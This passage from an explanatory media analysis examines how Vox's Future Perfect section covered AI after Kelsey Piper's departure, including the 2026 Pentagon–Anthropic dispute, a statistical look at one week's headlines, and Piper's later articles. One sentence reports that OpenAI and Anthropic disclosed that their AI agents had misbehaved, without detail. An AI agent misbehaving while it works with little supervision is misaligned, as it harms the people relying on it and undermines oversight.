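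A count of Future Perfect stories therefore understates how much a regular Vox reader would have learned about AI policy. That doesn't necessarily mean Vox moved the subject elsewhere after Piper left, since a foreign-policy correspondent would naturally cover chip exports no matter who was writing for Future Perfect.

### The Pentagon dispute and the misbehaving agents

In February 2026 Anthropic fell out with the US Defense Department over military use of Claude. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported on 15 February that the Pentagon wanted four leading labs to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development and battlefield operations. Anthropic objected to uses connected with autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

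The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to back down, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Officials said that if it refused, they might force it to hand over the technology and blacklist it from defence work. Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's products.

Levitz published *The AI industry’s civil war* (2026) in Vox five days after the deadline. The article explains what Anthropic and OpenAI "really believe" and presents the industry as split by conflicting worldviews as well as competing interests, much as Samuel had described the argument over extinction. Its section label is uncertain, and no article on the dispute with a confirmed Future Perfect label has been found. Few copies of the section's pages survive from those weeks, however, so Future Perfect may well have published one.

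The same caution applies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, several of them in October 2026, that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had misbehaved. No Future Perfect story about these disclosures has surfaced either, but the latest surviving copy of the section's front page is from 4 May, too early to have listed one.

### A week without an AI headline

That copy from May has ten dated stories from 24 to 30 April 2026. None has a headline about AI, although the page also promotes one AI column. This does not necessarily mean that the section had lost interest in AI.

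If one in ten of the section's stories were about AI, close to Walsh's share in the autumn, and each story's subject were independent of the others, the chance of ten in a row without AI would be about 35 percent (0.9^10). At one story in five it would be 11 percent, and at three in ten about 3 percent. So the page is fair evidence that AI did not fill a third of the section that spring, but ten stories are too few to distinguish a share of one in ten from one in twenty. Stories also cluster around events, which makes a single week even less informative.

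In an older copy of the front page, apparently from spring 2023, three of the first ten headlines are about AI: one on a call by AI leaders for labs to pause work on powerful systems, one on how to test models, and one on fake images. The newer copy has none, but the older one dates from a time when the proposed pause was major news, so it would exaggerate AI's usual share. Vox's home page of 17 January 2026 falls between the two, with one AI story among the four labelled Future Perfect.

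At ten stories a week, the section would have published about 700 between August 2025 and December 2026, and the May page includes less than 2 percent of them. Finding a trend would require pages from regular intervals before and after August 2025, with the same rule for what counts as an AI story.

### Piper's AI articles at The Argument

Piper's writing at her new magazine gives some idea of what Future Perfect lost. Her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* insisted on asking whether the book's claim was true. *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, published on 10 December 2025, argued against people who console themselves that the technology will fade. AI "isn't going away or even slowing down", Piper wrote, and she asked what should follow from that. Both articles argue directly about how powerful AI is and how seriously to take it, whereas Samuel's essay on the book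 examined the assumptions behind each side. Neither of Piper's articles is an investigation built on leaked documents, as her OpenAI stories were. None of the ten Future Perfect stories appears to be one either, so that kind of reporting may have depended more on particular sources inside OpenAI in 2024 than on which magazine employed her.
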